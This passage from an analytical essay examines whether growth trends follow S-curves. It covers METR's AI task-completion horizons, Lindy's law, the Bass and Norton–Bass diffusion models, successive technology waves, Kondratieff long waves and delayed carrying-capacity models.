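Later models soon passed that level. METR published a figure for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, according to the update log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that figure as about five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date. Its horizon, corrected in March, was about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of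 at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

These estimates are uncertain because METR has few tasks that take people longer than a day. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how other assumptions would change Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves for the probability of success lower it by up to 35%, and leaving out public tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are also uncertain, and correcting for that might lower the horizon by about 30%, although the analysis cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Only the largest of these adjustments, a 60% cut, lowers the figure to about the implied ceiling. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but that doesn't explain the jump either, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*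 (2026) found that the new estimates generally lay within the old intervals.

The exponential trend was also too low. At a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of five hours would have grown to only 6.4 hours in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

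METR gives two reasons on its website for not fitting a logistic curve to the horizons. The first is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, but that would also be true if the ceiling were still far off. The second, stronger reason is that early data barely constrain the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the later training in step-by-step reasoning. The paper includes a theorem on how such products can keep growing quickly until the last component levels off. They dated the two midpoints to November 2024 and June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then diverges from it. Measurements from the first half of 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence against the single curve than against the idea that reasoning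 will level off.

There is still little evidence from after July. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Performance was weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on harder-to-check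 work may not have sped up in the same way.

Others doubt that the benchmark describes ordinary work at all. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its own research tasks and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work, but it doesn't make the February forecast more accurate, because that forecast concerned METR's own series.

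### A rule of thumb and a question about the scale

Alexander put the February paper first in Astral Codex Ten's list of misjudged S-curves. He agrees that every exponential must end, but objects that forecasters keep placing the end at the time of their forecast. Someone who understands the process can do better, for instance by calculating the top speed of a type of jet engine. For a process nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, under which we should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

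The rule has a simple form. If a trend has lasted T years and the present is a random moment in its life, the probability that it lasts at least x more years is

P = T / (T + x)

If we count from 2019, the era of rapid AI progress has lasted seven years (T = 7). It then has a one-half chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance of lasting less than two more, which is the figure Alexander gives. He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because the probability of lasting longer falls too slowly as the time increases.

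The rule is more useful as a check on confidence than as a forecast. Its result depends on the start date chosen, and Alexander notes that 2017 would also be defensible, which lowers the 22% to 18%. People also don't look at trends at random moments, since a trend attracts attention when it is most dramatic. And the rule doesn't predict what happens after a trend breaks. Applied to the American population in 1910, after 120 years of census data, it gives a 25% chance that the pattern would break within forty years. The break came soon after that, and growth went up.

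In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian criticised METR's measure on statistical grounds after reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on its 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved and found that difficulty barely changes for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

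Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to the logarithm of METR's horizons. They warn that difficulty might flatten or steepen again on longer tasks, and that nobody could tell from the existing suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a separate reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), also supports the growth trend. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

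An S-curve's inflection point depends on the scale. A series that is logistic in hours has a midpoint, but its logarithm only bends downwards and has no inflection. The February fit's midpoint of 6 June 2025 therefore applies to ability measured in hours. The ceiling doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because a series that stops rising in hours also stops rising in logarithms or any other unit that preserves the order. Of the fit's two implications, only the ceiling could be tested with later models.

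### A forecast that held

Frank Bass, the marketing scholar behind the Bass model, applied it to colour television in the United States after only a few years of substantial sales. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) he forecast that annual sales would peak in 1968. Manufacturers expected growth to continue and had built far more picture-tube capacity than his forecast would justify. Sales levelled off at about the time he predicted and dipped in 1970.

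Bass's forecast for colour televisions benefited from looking only a few years ahead and from covering only first purchases, which are limited by the number of households. It also helped that nothing much better than a colour set arrived in the meantime. Sales later rose well past the 1968 level as families replaced their first sets and bought second ones, so even this forecast succeeded only for first purchases.

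Pearl and Reed's curve could also be counted a success up to 1950, since an error of about 1% after forty years would satisfy most planners. It failed later, but nothing in the record up to 1950 distinguished it from a forecast that would keep holding.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Forecast | When the series left the curve | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| US population | After 1950, four decades beyond the data | New wave of growth |
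| Coal and gas shares | Within a few years | Changed relative advantage, set off by a political shock |
| Nuclear share | After about 2000 | Political shock and rising costs |
| Wind and solar capacity | Within a few years | Wrong ceiling, as relative advantage changed |
| AI time horizons | At once | Wrong ceiling |

The clearest case of a changed relative advantage is margarine and butter, from Fisher and Pry's list of substitutions. Their figures imply that margarine would have 90% of the American market by 1985, but its share never rose much above three quarters. Butter then recovered as buyers began to worry about the trans fats in margarine, and by the mid-2000s Americans were again eating more butter than margarine. The forecast failed because people changed their minds about which product was better, not because of the data or the size of the market.

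Political shocks are harder to separate from changes in relative advantage. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many voters and governments against nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But American utilities had begun cancelling orders before 1979, because reactors were becoming more expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The oil embargo of 1973 was political in origin but took effect through prices. In both cases, a forecaster who models costs would capture some of the effect.

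The distinction between a wrong ceiling and a new wave is the least certain of all. The American population had followed its curve for so long that something new must have happened after 1950, and demographers can identify what it was. With solar power and AI, growth never paused long enough to show where an earlier wave might have ended. Cheap Chinese panels or training in reasoning may have begun a new wave with its own ceiling, or growth may be a single process that the first fit got wrong. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the curve, such as when a distinct technology entered and how much of the growth it supplied.

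## Explanation by separate technologies, each with its own curve

The most common explanation of repeated waves is that each one belongs to a different technology. Growth slows as a technology nears its limit, and the series rises again when a successor with a higher limit takes over. *Dynamics of Change and Long Waves* (Nakicenovic, 1988) attributes the first wave in aircraft speed records to the piston engine and the second to the jet. Evidence beyond the shape of the series also supports this explanation. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which gives the first wave a physical limit, and historians know when the first jets flew.

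### Linked S-curves

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the idea among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He drew S-curves in pairs, with the new technology's curve starting below the top of the old one and ending above it. His horizontal axis showed development effort rather than time. A company could track how much each extra dollar of research improved its product and treat falling returns as a signal to look for a successor. In one of his examples, Du Pont kept improving nylon tyre cord and lost the market to polyester, which had more room to improve.

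Foster's choice of axis matters when fitting curves to dates, because a technology whose performance stops rising over time may have reached its limit, or its developers may have stopped spending money on it. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found the second kind of plateau in disk drives. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he reported that some manufacturers switched from ferrite to thin-film recording heads long before others. The firms that stayed with ferrite improved it well beyond the level at which their rivals had judged it exhausted. Each firm's decision to switch therefore helped set the ceiling in its own data.

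Christensen also described successors that develop in another market. Smaller disk drives held too little data for the established computers of the time, but buyers of smaller machines valued their size and weight. The drives improved in that market until they held enough data for the established one too. A forecaster who plotted only the capacity that established customers wanted would have seen the old drives approaching a plateau but no sign of their replacements.

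### Technologies that improve in steps

Linked S-curves rest on the assumption that each technology has only one wave. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using the performance histories of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and printers. They found no general support for a single S-curve. Performance typically stood still for long periods and then jumped, and competing technologies often overtook each other more than once. In one case they describe, gas discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead, so its plateau had not been its limit.

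Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stand still (the wait) and how far it will then jump (the step). They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, and it predicted better than the Bass and Gompertz curves. Steps were smaller and waits longer when more technologies were competing. Technologies with long average waits tended to take large steps.

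Some of these steps may come from the timing of product launches. Sood and colleagues suggest that firms may hold back a product until it is profitable to sell. If so, performance could rise more smoothly in the laboratory than in products on sale. Defenders of the S-curve can also argue that each jump comes from a new component or material with its own small curve. This is often true, but the argument makes the theory very hard to refute unless they define the separate technologies before looking at the jumps.

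### Two generations of one product

Sales figures make it easier to separate the waves, because manufacturers often count each generation of a product separately. John Norton and Frank Bass combined diffusion and substitution in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987), which they applied to computer chips. In their model, each generation spreads along a Bass curve:

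F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here t is the number of years since the generation's launch, p measures adoption without imitation, and q measures the strength of imitation. Before the launch, F is zero. When p is much smaller than q, the curve is almost logistic. If the second generation appears τ years after the first, their yearly sales are

S₁(t) = m₁F₁(t)[1 − F₂(t − τ)]

S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ)[m₂ + m₁F₁(t)]

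The first generation could reach sales of m₁ on its own, and m₂ is the additional market that only the second can reach. The second generation therefore gains new sales of m₂F₂ and takes sales of m₁F₁F₂ from the first.

Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.49 for both generations, the second arrives in year 16, m₁ is 100 and m₂ is 200.

| Year | First generation | Second generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
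| 8 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 12 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| 16 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 20 | 88 | 34 | 122 |
| 24 | 48 | 155 | 203 |
| 28 | 11 | 267 | 278 |
| 32 | 2 | 295 | 297 |

When the two equations are added, the sales that pass from one generation to the other cancel out:

S₁ + S₂ = m₁F₁(t) + m₂F₂(t − τ)

Total sales are therefore the sum of two S-curves, which is almost the same as the bi-logistic model. A good fit to total sales cannot show whether one generation replaced the other, so an analyst needs separate sales figures for each generation to find out.

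*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* points out that the original Norton–Bass equations do not distinguish between owners of the old generation who upgrade and people who skip it and go straight to the new one. The generalized version counts the two groups separately, which matters to a company forecasting its revenue.

Norton and Bass also kept p and q the same across generations, so that they could supplement a new chip's early sales data with data from older chips. *Analysis and quantification of technological cycles in high-technology industries* casts doubt on this assumption, because it found that the influence of adopters often differs significantly between successive generations. Models of this kind can still forecast well once a successor is on sale. Michalakelis (2009) reports quite accurate forecasts for the change from second- to third-generation mobile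 phones in several European countries.

### New waves without a new technology

The car is a partial exception to the rule of one technology per wave. Grübler and Nakicenovic (1991), in *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution*, show that cars replaced horses on American roads between about 1900 and 1930, with a characteristic time of some 15 years. The number of cars then kept growing, but more slowly. They attribute this later growth to uses that horses had never served, which cars created with the help of better steel, better fuel and towns laid out for driving. The car itself also improved a great deal, but on this account the second wave came mainly from a new market.

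Steel is harder still to explain this way. Grübler, in *Technology Diffusion in a Long-Wave Context*, fitted two logistic waves to world output, with ceilings of around 100 and 900 million tonnes. He attributed the first to the Bessemer process, which made mass production possible. The second coincided with the spread of the basic-oxygen process, but he explained it mainly by demand from carmakers and by new producers such as Japan.

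World steel output passed a billion tonnes in 2004 and has since almost doubled, mostly because of China. Steelmakers produced nearly all of the additional steel in basic-oxygen and electric-arc furnaces, which were both already well established when Grübler made his fit. A forecaster who expected new growth only from a successor to these processes would have missed the third wave.

### Adding curves and multiplying them

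If the waves belong to separate technologies and their curves add together, waves of equal size at equal intervals raise the total by the same amount each time, so percentage growth falls towards zero. For the series to look exponential, each wave must be larger than the last by a constant factor. If the trend grows at rate g and the waves are T years apart, that factor is e^(gT). With growth of 7% a year and a new wave every ten years, it is e^0.7, or about two, so the tenth wave must be about 500 times the size of the first. The factor was larger for chip density, where each wave's ceiling was roughly 8 to 20 times the one before.

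Adding the curves together doesn't explain why successors should keep growing in this way, but multiplying them does, because the same percentage improvement adds more when the starting level is higher. Multiplication also suits technologies that work together. For example, the electricity that a dollar's worth of solar panels generates depends on the panels' efficiency multiplied by the area of panel a dollar buys.

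The theorem by Ge and colleagues describes such products. They write σ(x) for the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at zero. Their function multiplies k of these curves, with midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

If α is at least 2, f passes through three phases.

| Time | Behaviour of f(x) |
|---|---|
| x below 0 | Grows like e^(kx) |
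| x from 0 to kα | Roughly exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²] |
| x above kα | Stays between 1/4 and 1 |

The percentage growth rate is easier to follow than the function itself. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so their growth rates add up. A logistic curve σ has a proportional growth rate of 1 − σ, and therefore

d(ln f)/dx = [1 − σ(x − α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Long before the first midpoint, every bracket is close to 1, so the total is close to k. Each bracket falls to zero as its own curve saturates. With four curves spaced four units apart, the growth rate is 3.98 at x = 0, 2.5 at the second midpoint, 1.5 at the third and 0.5 at the fourth.

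The percentage growth rate of a pure product therefore falls throughout. On a logarithmic scale, the series bends downwards from the start and never has a second burst of growth. Ge and colleagues describe the product's middle phase as continued exponential progress, although they add that the rate of growth decays. The formula also oddly implies that technologies contribute long before anyone has invented them. At x = 0, the fourth curve is still sixteen units from its midpoint, yet it accounts for a quarter of the growth.

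Ge and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-part model of AI time horizons, where the factor for reasoning is 1 + γσ. This factor equals 1 before training in reasoning begins, so it has no effect. As σ goes from 0 to 1, the factor rises to 1 + γ and stays there. On a logarithmic scale, this adds a step of height ln(1 + γ), so growth can speed up again when a new technology arrives.

Steps that each multiply performance by the same factor can sustain an exponential trend. If each new technology multiplies performance by four (γ = 3) and one arrives every four years, the average growth rate is ln(4)/4, or 0.35 a year, and performance doubles every two years. The past trend doesn't show how many more steps will come. If new technologies stop arriving, growth ends once the last factor saturates, as Ge and colleagues also conclude. They acknowledge that researchers still have to validate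 the assumption that the components multiply.

Whether to add or multiply the curves depends on how the technologies relate. Jet engines replaced piston engines and did not multiply their power, so treating the two as factors would be wrong. Many systems mix both relationships, with parts that multiply each other's performance and competing designs for each part.

### Curves within curves

Modis has argued that large S-curves contain smaller ones. Sales of a single computer model follow an S-curve within the curve of its product family, and the family's curve lies within that of the technology. The curves nest this way because the products share a market or physical limit. Products can replace one another for decades, but their combined growth is bounded by that limit, which no single product sets.

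This idea is more useful for forecasting than a plain succession of waves, because the outer curve limits the waves still to come. Suppose ten waves of equal size make up a logistic curve with a characteristic time of 50 years. Their midpoints fall where the outer curve passes 5%, 15%, 25% and so on. In the middle of the outer curve, a new wave arrives about every 4.6 years, but the last two are almost 14 years apart. Longer gaps between successors, or smaller gains from each, would be a sign that the outer limit was near.

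In practice it is hard to know whether an outer curve exists. Analysts can break up a smooth S-curve into smaller ones in many ways, much as three logistic waves can imitate a single Gompertz curve. The outer ceiling is also hard to estimate, as with any unfinished curve, and there are far fewer data points because each inner wave supplies only one. The "hyperlogistic" for chips and the "superlogistic" for the American population were outer curves of this kind.

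### Long waves in the economy

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff proposed in the 1920s that capitalist economies rise and fall in waves lasting about 50 years. According to Nakicenovic, these waves occur because many important substitutions happen at the same time across industries. Growth is strong while the substitutions are under way and weak after they saturate, until new technologies start another round.

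The common cause here is that technologies depend on one another. Railways needed steel and coal, and they also carried coal to the steelworks and opened distant markets for the steel. Each industry's growth helped the others grow, and they tended to reach their limits together. This mechanism only requires the main growth periods to overlap, so the inventions can appear in different years.

The clearest evidence comes from American transport networks. Grübler and Nakicenovic fitted logistic curves to the length of canals, railways and paved roads and found midpoints in 1836, 1891 and 1946, exactly 55 years apart. Railway networks in several industrial countries also stopped growing in the 1920s, although they had started at different dates. When Grübler and Nakicenovic grouped many such processes from around the world, they found three clusters, which saturated in about 1865, 1930 and 1995.

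However, those clusters are 65 years apart, while the price waves Nakicenovic used to date the cycle last about 50 years. Three networks give only two intervals, too few to establish a regular cycle. Grübler and Nakicenovic also collected 265 cases of diffusion in the United States, with an average characteristic time of 41 years and a standard deviation of 42. Many took only 15 to 30 years. There is no obvious reason for processes of such different lengths to follow one schedule. And if the theory requires only that the long ones overlap, almost any selection of important technologies will appear to support it.

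The price waves are doubtful too. Nakicenovic dated their turning points by subtracting a 51-year moving average from the price index and smoothing the remainder over 25 years. These steps preserve swings of about 50 years better than shorter or longer ones, so even random price movements would come out as waves several decades long. He acknowledged that such smoothing can introduce spurious fluctuations. Some of the peaks are visible in the original prices, but they fall close to the War of 1812, the American Civil War and the First World War.

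Patents offer a test that doesn't depend on prices. In *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation*, Andersen (1999) divided American patents granted between 1890 and 1990 into 56 fields. For each field she calculated a stock of patents in which each patent's weight falls to zero over 30 years. Between 1920 and 1990 the stocks went through 172 periods of sustained growth, and 50 of the 56 fields had more than one. Of the 140 periods that were long enough to fit, 106 met her criteria for a logistic curve.

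This is weaker support for S-curves than it seems. Andersen cut each series at its troughs and peaks. In a smooth series, growth is slow just after a trough and just before a peak, so the piece in between will usually look S-shaped whatever caused the growth. Her curve also had four adjustable parameters, including the starting level, and some periods had only five observations.

Her take-off dates are more informative. She defined a take-off as the year in which a field completed a quarter of its rise. Take-offs were common from 1920 to 1934, stopped until 1946, and were then common again until about 1972. This pattern could reflect two upswings of long waves, or take-offs that were spread at random except for a gap during the late Depression and the Second World War. The durations also varied, from a few years to several decades. Andersen considered the evidence too thin to decide between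 long waves and changes that begin in particular industries, which is fair given that the data contain only two groups of take-offs.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen rejects cycles and describes technological progress as a trend that tends to accelerate, with ups and downs that only look periodic. He extrapolates this trend to a "singularity" around 2040, a forecast no more reliable than one based on a 50-year cycle. His objection to cycles does not depend on that forecast, because irregular bursts of progress can by themselves produce a few peaks that look evenly spaced.

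Nakicenovic's forecasts have not supported his case. In 1988 he estimated that world air travel had passed the midpoint of its growth in 1977 and would not double again, but by 2019 it had grown about fivefold. He also expected a new upswing to start around the turn of the century and last into the 2030s, but productivity growth in the United States and much of Europe slowed from about 2005.

### The date of the next successor

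Nakicenovic called the 50-year timing the most important open question. Interdependence can explain why technologies rise and saturate together, but not why a new group takes half a century to appear. The other models don't explain when new technologies appear either. Norton and Bass's model takes the launch date τ as an input. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

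The Step And Wait model estimates waiting times for the next improvement in a known technology, but not for the invention of a new one. *Mapping Technological Trajectories* (Bergeaud, Gozen and Van Reenen, 2026) found that a country's initial research spending, education and defence spending predict its later technological path. These predictors give some idea of where progress is likely, but not of when a particular successor will appear.

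Without a theory that predicts when new technologies will arrive, an analyst can explain any past wave by naming the technology that came before it, but can forecast only from successors that already exist. Such forecasts can still give useful warning, because new technologies often take many years to matter. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, but in Andersen's data semiconductor patents did not take off until 1963, so an observer who knew about the transistor had sixteen years to consider what it might do. An analyst could have estimated the limit of vacuum tubes from their performance alone, but not when they would be replaced.

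## Explanation by a ceiling that rises with growth

A series can rise more than once without any change of technology if the limit on its growth moves. A mobile network that has run out of new customers in the cities will grow again once its masts reach the countryside, even though the phones are the same. In this explanation, all the waves belong to one process, and a plateau is a period when growth has caught up with its ceiling. The idea is most useful if growth itself raises the ceiling, because a forecaster could then calculate when the next wave is due. Theories that attribute each wave to a separate technology do not allow this calculation.

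### A ceiling with an S-curve of its own

Meyer and Ausubel kept the logistic equation but replaced its constant ceiling with one that climbs along a logistic curve:

dN/dt = rN[1 − N/K(t)]

K(t) = K₁ + K₂/(1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

K₁ is the original ceiling and K₂ is the amount eventually added to it. The addition follows its own S-curve, with growth rate s and midpoint t₀. This curve represents the invention and spread of technologies that raise the ceiling.

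The series is flat while N is close to K₁, and growth resumes as K(t) rises. The whole existing population contributes to this second rise, whereas in a sum of two logistic curves the later wave starts from almost nothing and grows independently. If England's ceiling had jumped overnight from 5 to 53 million, its growth rate would have risen from near zero to 91% of r. Growth resumes more gently when the ceiling rises gradually. If the ceiling rises slowly compared with r, the population stays just below it, about 1/r years behind, and the data then trace the ceiling's curve and contain little information about r.

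Meyer and Ausubel applied the model to the populations of England and Japan, and reported that these two-pulse histories "appear to verify the model". This is weak evidence because the model has six parameters, counting the starting level, as many as the bi-logistic model, and they had already helped Marchetti and colleagues fit both histories with sums of logistic curves. Those sums level off at 53 million people in England and 136 million in Japan. England's census counted 53 million in 2011 and more than 56 million in 2021. Japan's population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has since shrunk. The model can't produce that decline, because it keeps the population below a ceiling that only rises.

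### What lifts the ceiling

Without some restriction on the ceiling, the model would fit almost anything. If g is the proportional growth rate of N, the logistic equation can be rearranged as

K(t) = N/(1 − g/r)

For any series that always grows more slowly than r, this formula gives a ceiling that reproduces the data perfectly. That ceiling depends on r, which the analyst has to get from another source. According to the two-wave fit, England had 16.9 million people in 1850 and its population was growing by 1.4% a year. The ceiling at that date was therefore 32 million if r was 3% a year, or 56 million if r was 2%.

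The model's explanation of growth therefore depends on what it assumes about K(t). In Meyer and Ausubel's model, the ceiling depends only on the date. The equations don't explain why it starts to rise when it does, so t₀ and K₂ have to be estimated from the data, as does a successor's launch date when each wave has its own technology. Marchetti and colleagues had already illustrated the underlying idea with biology. Most animals live in a niche of constant size, but bacteria that evolve an enzyme for digesting a new part of their broth acquire a higher limit, and a new logistic curve begins. Humans keep inventing, so their limits keep shifting. Marchetti and colleagues conceded in the same paper that nobody had built a model of this kind that could run forward into the future on its own.

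The American population outgrew the ceiling that Pearl and Reed estimated for it. A rising ceiling can describe the post-war growth afterwards, but predicting it would have required a theory of what changes the ceiling.

### A ceiling built by past growth

Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, proposed such a theory. They assumed that a population creates part of its own ceiling, and that the work takes time:

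dN/dt = γN − CN²/K(t)

K(t) = A + BN(t − τ)

Here γ is the rate of gains minus losses, and C measures how strongly members compete with one another, net of any cooperation. If time is measured in units of 1/γ and the other quantities are rescaled to match, the two equations become one:

dx/dt = x − x²/(a + b·x(t − τ))

The term x is growth without limits. The term x²/(a + b·x(t − τ)) is the growth lost to competition, which increases with crowding and takes effect immediately. Its denominator is the ceiling, where a is the part that nature or earlier history provides and b·x(t − τ) is the part the population built through its activity τ units of time ago. Each unit of past size adds b units to the present ceiling. For a mobile network, a might be the number of customers within reach of the first masts, and b the number of additional customers the operator can serve for each customer who was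 paying τ years earlier.

The position of the delay matters. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson had put one into the logistic equation in a different place:

dN/dt = rN[1 − N(t − τ)/K]

In Hutchinson's equation the ceiling K is fixed, but the brake on growth depends on the population τ years earlier. When N reaches K, the brake still reflects a smaller population, so N keeps growing and peaks τ years after crossing K. It then falls, and keeps falling after it drops below K, because the brake now reflects a population that was above K. The result is an oscillation around K, which dies out if rτ is below π/2 and otherwise continues indefinitely. Long delays produce large swings. With rτ = 5, a population that starts from a very low level reaches about 55 times K before it crashes. The equation does not produce a series of rising plateaus, because K is the only level above zero at which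 the population can come to rest.

In the equation of Yukalov and colleagues, competition depends on the present population x, so x stops growing when it reaches the ceiling and cannot overshoot a rising one. The delay affects only the ceiling, which rises after x has levelled off.

### The staircase

Suppose that x stood at x₀ until time zero. During the next τ units of time the ceiling is constant at a + bx₀, and x follows an ordinary logistic curve towards it. If the delay is long enough, x arrives and stays there. From time τ onwards the delayed term replays this first rise, and the ceiling climbs to a plus b times the first plateau. The population follows, and one delay later its second rise lifts the ceiling again. The plateaus are therefore approximately

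P₁ = a + bx₀

Pₙ₊₁ = a + bPₙ

With a = 1 and x₀ = 0.1, they come out as follows.

| Plateau | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5.1 | 34.2 |
| Final level | 2 | none | none |

Each rise is b times the one before. If b is below 1, the rises shrink and the series approaches a final ceiling of a/(1 − b). If b equals 1, the rises are equal and long-run growth is linear. If b is above 1, the rises get larger and the long-run trend is exponential. Yukalov and colleagues found the same regimes when they solved the equation numerically with delays of 10 and 20.

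The calculation is approximate because it assumes x has time to reach each plateau. In the example with b = 1, a delay of 10 time units lets x reach 99.9% of the first plateau before the ceiling begins to rise. With a delay of 5 it reaches 94%, and with a delay of 3 only 67%, so there is hardly a plateau. With no delay, b = 0.5 gives a single S-shaped rise to 2. As a rule of thumb, a visible staircase needs a delay longer than the characteristic time of the rise, which is 4.39 in these units. A technology with a characteristic time of ten years would need a delay of well over ten years.

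The approximation also gets worse over many steps, even when the delay is long. The population responds to its ceiling gradually, so each rise is slightly smoother than the last, and the steps eventually blend into a smooth trend. In a linear approximation with b = 1, the ripple around the long-run trend loses about 4% of its height at each step when the delay is 20, and about 13% when the delay is 10.

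### Predictions

The delayed ceiling makes much stronger predictions than a sum of logistic curves, in which every wave can have any date and any size.

The time between successive waves is the delay plus a short response time of about 1/r. A technology with r = 0.44 a year and a delay of 20 years would start a new wave roughly every 22 years. If its waves came 10, 30 and 15 years apart, a fixed delay could not explain them.

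**Heights.** Three successive plateaus are enough to calculate both constants, with b = (P₃ − P₂)/(P₂ − P₁) and a = P₂ − bP₁. For example, plateaus at 10, 25 and 55 give b = 30/15 = 2 and a = 5, so the fourth should be at 5 + 2 × 55 = 115. Testing the relationship requires at least four plateaus, and England and Japan each have two.

In this explanation, past growth is enough to start the next wave, without any new invention, policy or market. A forecaster in the middle of a plateau would therefore expect the series to rise again even if no successor were in sight. A long period without growth should be followed, one delay later, by another such period.

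The last prediction reverses the usual reading of a plateau, but how far the series will eventually rise is very sensitive to b. With a = 1 and x₀ = 0.1, the third plateau is 2.8 if b is 0.9, 3.1 if b is 1, and 3.4 if b is 1.1. The series with b = 0.9 will end at 10, while the other two have no limit. An analyst who has seen three waves could easily confuse them. Estimating the final level from a few waves is therefore difficult in the same way as estimating the ceiling of a single unfinished curve from annual observations.

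### Whether a fixed delay is plausible

Several processes in technology do turn past sales into room for growth after a delay. Companies spend their earnings on research and new factories, governments build roads and power lines for products that people already own, and universities train more engineers for industries that have been hiring. But the delays differ, since a factory may take three years and a research programme fifteen.

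If past growth raises the ceiling after a range of delays, an average over past levels replaces x(t − τ) in the equation, which blurs each step of the staircase. With a mean delay of 20 and a standard deviation of 10% of that mean, the ripple loses about a fifth of its height at every step. With a standard deviation of 20%, it loses more than half, and the plateaus have almost disappeared after three or four steps. The model therefore needs a mechanism that makes most of the added room arrive at about the same time.

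Some industries have such a rhythm. Mobile operators have launched a new generation of networks roughly every ten years since about 1980, partly because companies agree on common standards and governments auction the frequencies, both on timetables that can change. Income from one generation helped to pay for the next, as in the model. But each generation was also a distinct technology, so the waves fit the rival explanation equally well.

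The linear term bx(t − τ) is another strong assumption, because it means that the thousandth unit of past growth raises the ceiling as much as the first. If returns diminish, b falls as the series rises, and a staircase that began with b above 1 will eventually level off. The ceiling also depends on the population at only one past moment. If a technology's use fell, its ceiling would fall one delay later, even though people would usually still know how to build it. The equation suits only absolute quantities, since a market share cannot exceed 100%.

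The sign of b is uncertain too. In *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012) list farming, fertiliser and fossil fuels among the things that raised the limit on human numbers, but add that fossil fuels also warm the climate and make the oceans more acidic. One activity can raise the ceiling after a few years and lower it after a century, which a single b and a single τ cannot represent. If b is negative, growth lowers its own ceiling. If b is below −1 and the delay is long, the population swings more and more widely until it dies out. In one example from the 2009 paper, with a = 3, b = −1.25 and a delay of 20, it dies out at time 150.

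### The search for evidence

No published estimate of a, b and τ appears to exist for any technology. The 2009 paper compares its curves with data only by eye. It describes them as "very similar" to figures on energy production and consumption in BP's annual statistical review, and also notes a likeness to the growth of cities, the percentage of women in economics and the growth of cells. It leaves quantitative work for later.

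A visual match with the energy data is not enough to confirm a rising ceiling. In BP's figures, which begin in 1965, world energy use paused in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1980s. Both pauses followed oil shocks, which are an obvious outside cause.

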